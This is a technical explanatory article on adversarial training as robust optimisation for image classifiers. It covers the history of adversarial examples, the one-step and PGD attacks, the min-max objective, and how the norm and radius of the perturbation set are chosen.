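# Adversarial training as robust optimisation, and small-perturbation invariance as a prior on learned features

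## Adversarial examples and the worst-case training objective

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to answer correctly on each training example and on slightly altered versions of it. During training, an algorithm searches for the alteration that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on the altered example. Researchers developed the method for neural networks after 2013, mostly on images, as a defence against tampered inputs. Some have since used it to influence which patterns a network learns to rely on.

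### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that maps an input x to a label y. Here the input is usually an image, represented as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 that give the brightness of each pixel (three numbers per pixel in a colour image). The label is one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "the digit 7". A neural network computes the function in layers, and its parameters θ (theta), a long list of adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. For each input, the network outputs a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

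The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on one example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) describes the ideal model as the one that minimises the risk, the expected loss over the distribution that generates the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so training minimises the average loss over a finite training set instead.

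Training lowers the loss by using gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input x, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter while the parameters stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes either gradient efficiently. Ordinary training doesn't use the input gradient, but an attacker can read from it almost directly how to change each pixel to raise the loss.

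Whether a change δ (delta) to an image counts as small depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel greyscale image by 0.01 produces a change with l-infinity size 0.01, l2 size 0.28 and l1 size 7.84. Brightening just one pixel by 0.28 produces a change with the same l2 size but an l-infinity size 28 times larger. All changes of size at most ε (epsilon) form a ball of radius ε, which is named after the norm, as in "l2 ball" or "l-infinity ball".

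*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) defines the representation of an input as the activations of the network's last layer before the output. The network turns these activations into a prediction using only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of them for each class, so the representation amounts to the list of features on which the network bases its decision.

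### The discovery of adversarial examples

Spam filters were vulnerable to adversarial examples before deep networks were. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) dates the first doubts about the security of machine learning to 2004 and describes early work in which a limited number of carefully chosen edits to an email got it past a linear filter.

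Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Their algorithm starts from a malicious file and takes gradient steps that lower the classifier's "malicious" score. If a step takes the file beyond a maximum distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to that distance. The method made a linear classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. They also attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and adding five to ten almost always got a file past a linear detector.

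The neural networks in the PDF test seemed much more robust because they were hard to search. Their score was nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave the attack almost no direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate files, the attack made progress again. Apparent robustness of this kind has been a problem in the field ever since.

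Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change, measured by l2 norm, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and produced altered photographs of various objects that a network labelled "ostrich". On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. Random noise did far less harm, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size. The altered images also often fooled networks with different designs or different training data, which makes the effect hard to attribute to a peculiarity of one training run.

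The two lines of work measured distance for different reasons. Biggio and colleagues used it to represent the attacker's effort, such as the number of keywords added to a PDF, whether or not a person would notice the changes. Szegedy and colleagues used it to find changes too small for a person to notice, which is what made their result interesting.

### The one-step attack

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a much faster attack and argued that linearity is enough to explain adversarial examples. Many people had blamed the complicated, non-linear shape of deep networks. Suppose that a classifier scores an image by a weighted sum w·x over n pixels, and that the average absolute weight is m. Shifting each pixel by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. For fixed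 m and ε, the effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

Neural networks are not linear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. So the attack treats the loss as if it were a straight line near x, and the altered image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

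The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss is linear, this is the change within the l-infinity ball that raises it the most. The same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself in an l2 ball, and a change to only the pixel with the largest gradient in an l1 ball. Goodfellow and colleagues called the l-infinity version the fast gradient sign method.

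This crude method worked well. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, perturbations of radius 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people could still read the altered digits easily despite the seemingly large radius.

The attack needs only one extra gradient, so it was fast enough to run throughout training. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples, but their search was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on a freshly attacked copy, and the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.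 Random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, so they rarely produce an example that is hard for the network. The 17.9% should be read with some caution because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. When the trained network still failed, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training aims at the standard objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

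Aloud: choose the parameters theta that minimise the expected loss, where the expectation runs over inputs x and labels y drawn from the data distribution D. Adversarial training inserts one more operation. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big].$$

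The trainer chooses the parameters θ that minimise the expected value of the largest loss that any change δ from the perturbation set S can cause when added to the input x. S contains the changes available to the adversary and is often a norm ball. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the worst δ, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over θ.

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary picks a separate change for each example. It is also inside the minimum over θ, so the adversary chooses after seeing the parameters. The label y does not depend on δ, which means the objective assumes that no change in S alters the correct answer. If S contains a change that turns a 3 into a 7, training will push the network to still classify it as a 3.

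Mądry and colleagues stress that if the worst loss in S is small, no change in S fools the network, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below 0.69 on an example means that the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so the network still classifies the example correctly. The guarantee is weaker for an average over many examples. Because losses are never negative, an average worst-case loss of 0.07 means that at most about one example in ten can reach 0.69, and no allowed change fools the network on the rest.

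The guarantee covers only the changes in S. A network that resists every change in a small l-infinity ball may still fail when someone rotates the image by a few degrees. The guarantee also covers only examples from D, and a low worst-case loss on the training set need not carry over to new images. The largest limitation is that nobody can, in general, compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. A search returns the worst change it finds, and the loss there is a lower bound on the true worst case. A low loss may therefore mean a robust network or a poor search, as with the PDF detectors. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with a stronger search of many steps.

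### From Wald to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace the idea of judging a choice by its worst outcome to the statistician Abraham Wald. In Wald's theory, a statistician picks a rule for turning data into decisions without knowing the true state of the world. Each rule has a risk, its expected loss, under each possible state, and the minimax rule is the one with the smallest maximum risk. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper already defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, agrees that the concepts were all there, "though not always under these names". Wald (1945) named the principle in the title *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. MacTutor also records a dispute over how much Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games.

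In Wald's framework, the opponent is nature, which picks the state of the world. In robust optimisation, which Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski set out in a 2009 textbook, the opponent picks only the problem's input data. An engineer or planner whose data may be slightly wrong specifies an "uncertainty set" of values the data could take, then looks for the solution with the best worst case over that set. The perturbation set in adversarial training derives directly from this uncertainty set.

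Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, review cases in which guarding against errors in the data is mathematically the same as adding a penalty on the solution. If a linear model is fitted by least squares and an adversary may shift the table of inputs by a total Euclidean size of γ (gamma), the worst-case error equals the ordinary error plus γ times the length of the coefficient vector. If the shift to each column of the table is bounded separately, the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute coefficients. This penalty tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero, so requiring robustness can make the model ignore some inputs altogether.

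Goodfellow and colleagues derived a closely related result for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. There the one-step attack is exact, and it reduces the margin, the score in favour of the correct class, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of absolute weight on a pixel therefore lowers the worst-case margin by ε. If a pixel contributes less than ε per unit of weight to the average margin, putting weight on it reduces the average worst-case margin, even though the pixel helps predict the label on unaltered images.

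Min-max training had appeared in machine learning before 2013. Biggio and colleagues cite earlier work of that kind and set it aside as too simple for realistic attackers. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that their adversarial training of deep networks could be seen as minimising the worst-case error. Two papers of November 2015 then made the min-max problem the starting point. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) stated it for any norm and any loss in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. Shaham and colleagues derived it from robust optimisation, with an uncertainty set around each training example, and showed that the existing recipes solved it approximately. Their own algorithm takes one step in the input to raise the loss and then one step in the parameters to lower it, which they expected to double the training time. Mądry and colleagues added an emphasis on a guarantee against a whole class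 of attacks, and evidence that large networks could come usefully close to it.

### Two uses of the same objective

Most of this work treats the objective as a security tool. The perturbation set describes what an attacker can do, so human perception matters only if the attacker has to avoid notice. For the PDF detector, the right set is the keywords that an attacker can add without breaking the file. Even one change in the set that still fools the network is a vulnerability, however odd it looks.

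Engstrom and colleagues read the same formula as a prior on features, meaning a preference built into training for some predictive features over others. If S contains changes that people ignore, such as those within a small l2 ball around a photograph, a network that does well on the min-max objective must ignore them too. It therefore cannot rely heavily on any pattern that such a change would erase or reverse. The hope is that the remaining patterns are closer to the ones people use. On this reading, choosing S means making a claim about human vision, and a network that resists most but not all of the changes may still have learned better features.

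Engstrom and colleagues compare this with convolution, the best-known case of building a human judgement into a network. The judgement here is that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so when the cat moves, the layer's responses move with it, and later layers can discard the position. The designer builds this property into the architecture, so each layer has it before any training, apart from effects at the image's edges. This works because a shift has a simple structure that weight-sharing can reproduce.

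The set of changes too faint for a person to care about has no such structure, or none that anyone has found. To use the min-max objective, the designer only has to describe the set and have some way of searching it. But the network then has to learn the tolerance, which is approximate and depends on how well the search went, and nothing ensures that it holds far from the training data. Any mistake in the description of the set also carries over into what the network learns to tolerate.

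## Choosing the norm and radius of the perturbation set

A small l2 ball around each image is the usual first choice for a set of changes that people ignore. It is a crude description of human vision, but it is simple, and almost everything inside it is harmless if the radius is small enough. Mądry and colleagues worked with the l-infinity ball. They wanted the set to capture which images look alike to a person, and left more comprehensive descriptions of this similarity to future research.

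### The case for the l2 ball

A small enough change to an image, in any direction, does not alter what a person thinks it shows. This is the main argument for using a norm ball as the perturbation set, because the designer does not need to know which particular patterns people ignore.

Among the common norm balls, only the l2 ball has no preferred directions. One can describe an image completely by its pixel values or by the strengths of the coarse and fine waves of brightness that add up to it. With suitable scaling, switching between the two descriptions is a rotation of the space of images, which preserves Euclidean length. A smooth shadow and a checkerboard of the same l2 length are therefore equally available to the adversary. The l-infinity ball is a cube aligned with the pixel axes, so its shape depends on the pixel grid. People see some patterns better than others, so treating all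 directions equally can't be quite right, but it is a sensible default for a designer who has no theory of vision to build in.

The ball also has only one parameter, which makes it practical to try several sizes. And it is easy to search. Attack algorithms take many steps, and after each one they move the change δ back to the nearest point of the set. For an l2 ball of radius ε, that takes one multiplication:

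$$\delta \leftarrow \delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right).$$

If the l2 ball has radius 3 and the change has length 6, the algorithm halves every entry. It then clips any pixel that falls below 0 or above 1, which can only shorten the change. The l-infinity ball is just as easy to handle, because the algorithm clips each entry to between −ε and ε. The l1 ball takes slightly more work, because the algorithm has to find a common amount by which to shrink every entry.

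Engstrom and colleagues' proposal allows any set of changes that people are robust to, not only this ball. Small norm-bounded changes are their example. They expect a network trained on such a set to be "encouraged to use similar features" to people's, and they call this effect a "human prior".

The claim should be no stronger than "encouraged", because the objective rules out some features that people don't use but doesn't make the network use the features that people do. Many different collections of features could satisfy the objective. A small ball also contains only a tiny part of the changes that people ignore. Brightening every value of a photograph by 0.1 hardly matters to a person, but at the usual ImageNet image size that change has an l2 length of about 39, far more than any radius in common use.

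### What a given radius allows

Engstrom and colleagues used an l2 radius of 3 on ImageNet. A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount a, the l2 length of the change is a times the square root of 150,528, or about 388a. A radius of 3 therefore permits every value to change at once by 3/388 = 0.0077, or about 2/255. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so this is a shift of about two steps, which few people would notice.

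The adversary can also use the whole length on a few pixels or a small patch. Turning a pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so turning three pixels white changes nine values and has length √9 = 3. Shifting every value in a 20 by 20 patch by about 22/255 has about the same length and may leave a faint blotch. A person might well see the specks or the blotch but would normally still say the photograph shows the same thing, which is all the objective requires.

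The l-infinity ball of radius 4/255 allows every value to change at once by about twice as much as the l2 ball does. Its corners lie at an l2 distance of 388 × 4/255 = 6.1 from the centre, about twice the l2 ball's radius. But unlike the l2 ball, it doesn't allow even one pixel to go from black to white, so neither ball contains the other.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard for robust networks with fixed radii. It uses an l2 radius of 0.5 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an l-infinity radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. These values come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

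| Dataset and set | Change if spread evenly over all values | Largest change to one value | Greatest l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 radius 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, l2 radius 3 | 2.0/255 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity radius 4/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

Most of the large difference between the l2 radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comes from image size. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 image, so the same change to every value has an l2 norm √49 = 7 times as large. A radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 thus permits the same uniform change as a radius of 3.5 on ImageNet. Anyone who copies a radius from one dataset to another has to correct for both image size and pixel scale. A radius of 3 for values from 0 to 1 becomes 765 for values from 0 to 255.

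Perturbation sets can also be compared by how much training against them lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, against many different sets. Its accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs was 75.8% after standard training, 62.8% after training with the l2 ball of radius 3, and 63.9% with the l-infinity ball of radius 4/255. These two sets lowered accuracy by about the same amount, despite their different shapes.

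The corners of an l1 ball are changes to a single value, but *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that l1 attacks mostly don't depend on large changes to a few values. On CIFAR-100, with a total budget of 4, all six combinations of network and attack kept at least 95% of their success when no value could change by more than 32/255. Under that cap, an attack that uses its whole budget has to change at least 32 values. The corners of a ball are evidently a poor guide to which changes make an attack succeed, although these were standard networks and robust ones may behave differently.

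### How the norm becomes a preference over weights

For a linear classifier, we can find the worst change to an input by hand. The classifier computes w·x + b, where x is the input and w is the list of weights, and predicts class +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise. If y is the true label, also +1 or −1, the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. A change δ to the input adds y(w·δ) to the margin, so the adversary chooses δ to make this term as negative as possible.

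Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one that lowers the margin most points along the weights, in the harmful direction. The worst change in the l2 ball is therefore −yεw divided by the length of w, and the margin left is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\; y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

In the l-infinity ball, the worst perturbation reduces the margin from m to m − ε‖w‖₁, as Goodfellow and colleagues found for their one-step attack. In the l1 ball, the worst perturbation changes only the input with the largest absolute weight, which reduces the margin to m − ε‖w‖∞. In each case, the norm applied to w is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. The usual losses fall as the margin grows, so the worst-case loss is the loss at the reduced margin. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial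 Perturbation*, use this fact to remove the inner maximisation.

A linear classifier with weights (3, 4) correctly classifies an example of class +1 with margin 2. The l2 norm of the weights is 5, so an l2 adversary with radius 0.3 can reduce the margin by 1.5, to 0.5, with the change (−0.18, −0.24). The l1 norm of the weights is 7, so an l-infinity adversary with the same radius can reduce the margin by 2.1, to −0.1, with the change (−0.3, −0.3), which causes a misclassification. An l1 adversary can reduce the margin by only 1.2.

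Part of that difference is due to size, because at equal radius the l-infinity ball contains the l2 ball, which contains the l1 ball. But the norms also favour different weights. Weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an l2 norm of 5, so at radius 0.3 the l2 adversary removes 1.5 from the margin of either. The l-infinity adversary removes 2.1 from the first and 1.5 from the second, while the l1 adversary removes 1.2 from the first and 1.5 from the second. If the two classifiers have equal margins on unchanged data, l-infinity training favours the one that relies on a single value, l1 training favours the one that spreads its weight, and l2 training has no preference. The effect is much stronger in a large image, where weights of l2 norm 1 spread evenly over 150,528 values have an l1 norm of 388.

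When some linear classifier gets every training example right, adversarial training with the same l2 radius for every example adds no preference that standard training lacks. Ordinary gradient descent on common losses already moves towards the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Salehi and Hassibi proved that this form of adversarial training reaches the same boundary, because its weights are the max-margin weights multiplied by a constant. The chosen weights can change if the radius differs between examples or the ball has another shape.

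This equivalence need not hold for deep networks. But if the l2 ball is small enough that the loss is approximately linear inside it, as the one-step attack assumes, the same argument gives a worst-case increase in the loss of about ε times the l2 norm of the input gradient. Training on a small l2 ball therefore favours networks whose loss changes slowly in every direction around each training image.

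### Robustness and regularisation

Practitioners already penalised large weights for another reason, to stop a model from fitting accidents of its training data. This is called regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for one important linear classifier the penalty and a form of robustness are the same thing. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is 1 − m when the margin m is below 1 and zero otherwise. For any norm, the weights that minimise

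$$c\,\lVert w\rVert+\sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\big)$$

also minimise the worst-case total hinge loss against an adversary who can change all the examples, provided that the sizes of the changes, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most c.

The proof requires that the training data not be linearly separable, so that every linear classifier puts at least one example on the wrong side of its boundary. That example's hinge loss is already positive, so the adversary can use the whole budget c on it and raise the total loss by c‖w‖. Spreading the budget over several examples cannot do better, because each unit of perturbation adds at most ‖w‖ to the loss of any example.

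Adversarial training gives each example its own budget, so with 1,000 examples the total perturbation can be 1,000 times as large as under a single shared budget. Xu and colleagues consider such sets overly conservative. With a separate budget of ε, the hinge loss on an example with margin m becomes 1 − m + ε‖w‖, or zero if that is negative. Only examples with margins below 1 + ε‖w‖ therefore contribute to the loss and penalise large weights.

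Xu and colleagues argue that standard regularisation amounts to assuming that disturbances are equally likely in every direction, and that a different perturbation set should work better where this is false. They suggest splitting the training data into two halves, treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing a norm that fits the differences. The resulting norm would reflect how the data vary, which may not match the variations people ignore.

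### Setting the radius

Since no formula gives the right radius, a workable procedure is to train at several radii, discard those that the data or human observers rule out, and choose among the rest according to what the network is for.

The range of radii tested should be wide. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks at nine l2 radii from 0.01 to 5. ResNet-50's accuracy on unchanged images was 75.7% at radius 0.01, 73.2% at 0.5, 70.4% at 1, 62.8% at 3 and 56.1% at 5. A perturbation of size 0.01, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step, and the network trained at that radius is almost as accurate as the standard one.

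If a photograph of a cat and one of a horse are less than twice the radius apart, the balls of allowed perturbations around them overlap, and no classifier can be right throughout both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proved that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists if all images of different classes are at least twice the radius apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest image, considering every image that could occur and not only those in the training set. It works because an allowed perturbation leaves an image within one radius of its own class and at least one radius from any other.

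Yang and colleagues measured l-infinity distances in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the distance is 0.094 after removing three faulty examples, or three times the radius. It is worth looking for duplicates with conflicting labels before concluding that a radius is impossible.

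For l2 balls, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use the distances between images of two classes to compute a lower bound on any classifier's error. They take 2,000 training images from each class and mark every pair of images from different classes that are at most twice the radius apart. Then they select as many marked pairs as possible without using any image twice. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each selected pair, so 400 selected pairs among the 4,000 images would mean an error rate of at least 10%.

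A low bound doesn't mean training will succeed. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond an l2 radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 cats and horses but worked up to 3.8 on the handwritten digits 3 and 7, even though the distances suggest the cats and horses are better separated.

Distances between sampled images also make large radii look safer than they are. According to *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), class separation describes only the region around the sampled data. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the lowest possible error may be zero for a finite sample but not for the underlying distribution, and gets stricter bounds by replacing each image with a cloud of nearby ones. A perturbation can also make a cat unrecognisable even if it is much smaller than the distance to any other image in the dataset.

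People therefore have to look at the changed images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide a usable template in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and collected the 2,629 test images on which it failed. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each changed image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people labelled the originals afterwards, so they could not recall the original when they judged the changed version. Their labels for the originals provide a baseline, since people misread some tiny photographs even when nothing has been changed. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the changed images.

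Bartoldson and colleagues accepted a changed image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images failed even though the radius easily passes the distance test. Three colleagues are a small panel, and a designer who relies on such a check should recruit outsiders. The attack should also target a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks fooled people more easily, so a check that uses only a standard network could approve too large a radius.

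The choice of radius depends on the intended use. Comparisons with published results use the leaderboard's radii. For security, the radius should reflect what an attacker can do. For shaping features, it depends on how fine the useful details are. Salman and colleagues reused the features of ImageNet networks for 12 other classification tasks and found that the best l2 radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. For most of the other datasets, radii about ten times smaller worked better.

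Salman and colleagues illustrate a possible reason why the relation between radius and accuracy differs between datasets. In their artificial dataset, one pixel is 0 in one class and a small number *a* in the other, and all other pixels are 0. A network trained with a radius larger than *a* learns to ignore the only pixel that distinguishes the classes. To test the idea on real data, they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. The relation between radius and accuracy in all 12 datasets then looked almost the same as in the two CIFAR collections. They do not consider this conclusive, because resolution is only a rough proxy for how fine the useful features are.

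### Too small and too large

If the radius is too small, the network can still rely on faint patterns that people ignore. But even a very small radius can change the features. Training at an l-infinity radius of 0.5/255, half a brightness step, lowered the ImageNet accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 by only two percentage points. A linear classifier trained on its features reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.2% for the standard network's features. Raising the radius sixteenfold, to 8/255, added only three more points, so most of the benefit came from training against changes too faint for anyone to object to.

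Too large a radius erases fine details that the task needs, and it can force the network to give one label to images that people would label differently. If the radius grows further, training eventually fails altogether. Salehi and Hassibi show that for a linear classifier a robust solution exists only if the l2 radius is smaller than the distance from the best boundary to the nearest example. Suppose a single feature equals 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other. A positive weight w gives every example a margin of 0.2w, which the adversary reduces to (0.2 − ε)w. At a radius of 0.3 this is −0.1w, so any positive weight produces errors, and a negative weight does worse. The best weight is zero, and the classifier then gives each class a probability of one half for every input. One warning sign is a training loss that stays near the value for guessing, which is 0.69 for two equally common classes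 and 2.30 for ten.

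## Solving the min-max problem in practice

Practitioners approximate the inner maximisation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack with smaller steps and projects the result back onto the perturbation set after each one. They then update the parameters on the perturbed images as if these were ordinary training data. Neither part is fully justified in theory, and either can fail without the training loss showing it.

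### The training loop

For each batch of training images, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every image x, pick a random change δ inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input, at x + δ, while the parameters stay fixed.
3. Move δ by a step of size α (alpha) in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If δ has left the set, move it back to the nearest point of the set, then clip the altered pixels to between 0 and 1.
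5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the final x + δ, and move the parameters a small step against it.

As in the one-step attack, the direction in step 3 is the sign of the gradient for an l-infinity ball and the gradient itself, here scaled to length 1, for an l2 ball:

$$\text{l-infinity:}\quad \delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

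$$\text{l2:}\quad \delta\leftarrow P_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)$$

If δ is longer than ε, P shortens it to length ε by the multiplication given in the previous section. Neither update depends on the overall size of the gradient. When a network is confident and correct, its loss is almost flat around the image, so steps proportional to the gradient would barely change δ. The same kind of flatness stalled the early attacks on PDF detectors.

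Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.5, 0.8), the l2 radius is 0.5, and the step size is 0.2. The current change to the pixels is (0.36, 0.20), and the gradient there is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the gradient by 5 and multiplying by 0.2 gives the step (0.12, 0.16). A gradient of (0.003, 0.004) would give the same step, because dividing by the length leaves only the direction. The change becomes (0.48, 0.36), which has length 0.6, so the projection multiplies it by 0.5/0.6 to get (0.40, 0.30). The altered pixels are now 0.9 and 1.1. Clipping lowers 1.1 to 1, so the final change is (0.40, 0.20).

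The steps must add up to at least the radius. Engstrom and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks with an l2 radius of 3 and seven steps of 0.5, which add up to 3.5. A search that starts at the unchanged image and keeps going in one direction therefore reaches the edge of the ball on the sixth step. With seven steps of 0.1, the same search would get no further than 0.7 from the image, so the network would be trained only against perturbations up to that size, even if the reported radius were 3.

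A search that begins at a random point needs more steps. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. A start chosen uniformly from a ball of radius 3 therefore has a length of about 3 but almost no component along the loss gradient. If the gradient kept pointing the same way, seven steps of 0.5 would raise that component to about 2.4. For testing, Engstrom and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.375, which would raise it to 2.95. They also tried 100 steps and saw only a marginal effect on accuracy. Raising the number of steps until the result stops changing is a simple way to check that a search is long enough.

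Mądry and colleagues used the two l-infinity settings below, and the l2 settings are those of Engstrom and colleagues.

| Setting | Radius | Steps | Total path divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity, training | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, training | 8/255 | 7 of 2/255 | 1.75 |
| ImageNet, l2, training | 3 | 7 of 0.5 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, l2, testing | 3 | 20 of 0.375 | 2.5 |

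Fewer, larger steps would cover the same distance with less computation. But a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the algorithm computed it, and a long step follows it far outside that region.

### How well the search does

A gradient search stops at a nearby peak of the loss, and a deep network's loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. For a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball, each time until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The final losses were also far lower on robust networks than on standard ones.

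The peaks were nonetheless in different places. Pairs of them were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the corresponding changes to the input were nearly at right angles. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss was lower in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So many different changes raise the loss by almost the same amount, and a single search usually finds one of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

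Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could have an isolated, much higher peak that gradient searches rarely reach. Even the small differences between known peaks matter for images near the decision boundary. The MNIST network classified 93.2% of test digits correctly when the attacker ran one search of 40 steps per digit, 90.4% with 20 such searches, and 89.3% with 20 searches of 100 steps. During training, they ran only one search per image in each epoch (one pass through the training set), because the next epoch would start from a new random point.

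### Network size and the first results

A robust network has to give the same label to a whole ball around each image, which can require a much more complex boundary than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues started on MNIST with a network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could learn to classify digits with standard training, but when trained against PGD at radius 0.3, they put every image in the same class. Larger networks learned to classify digits under this attack, and the worst-case loss fell as network size increased.

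On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a PGD-trained network ten times wider mainly improved its accuracy on unperturbed images, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Accuracy under a 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The best results in 2017 were 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, though the CIFAR-10 figure has long been out of date. These results mattered because stronger attacks soon broke most other defences of that period.

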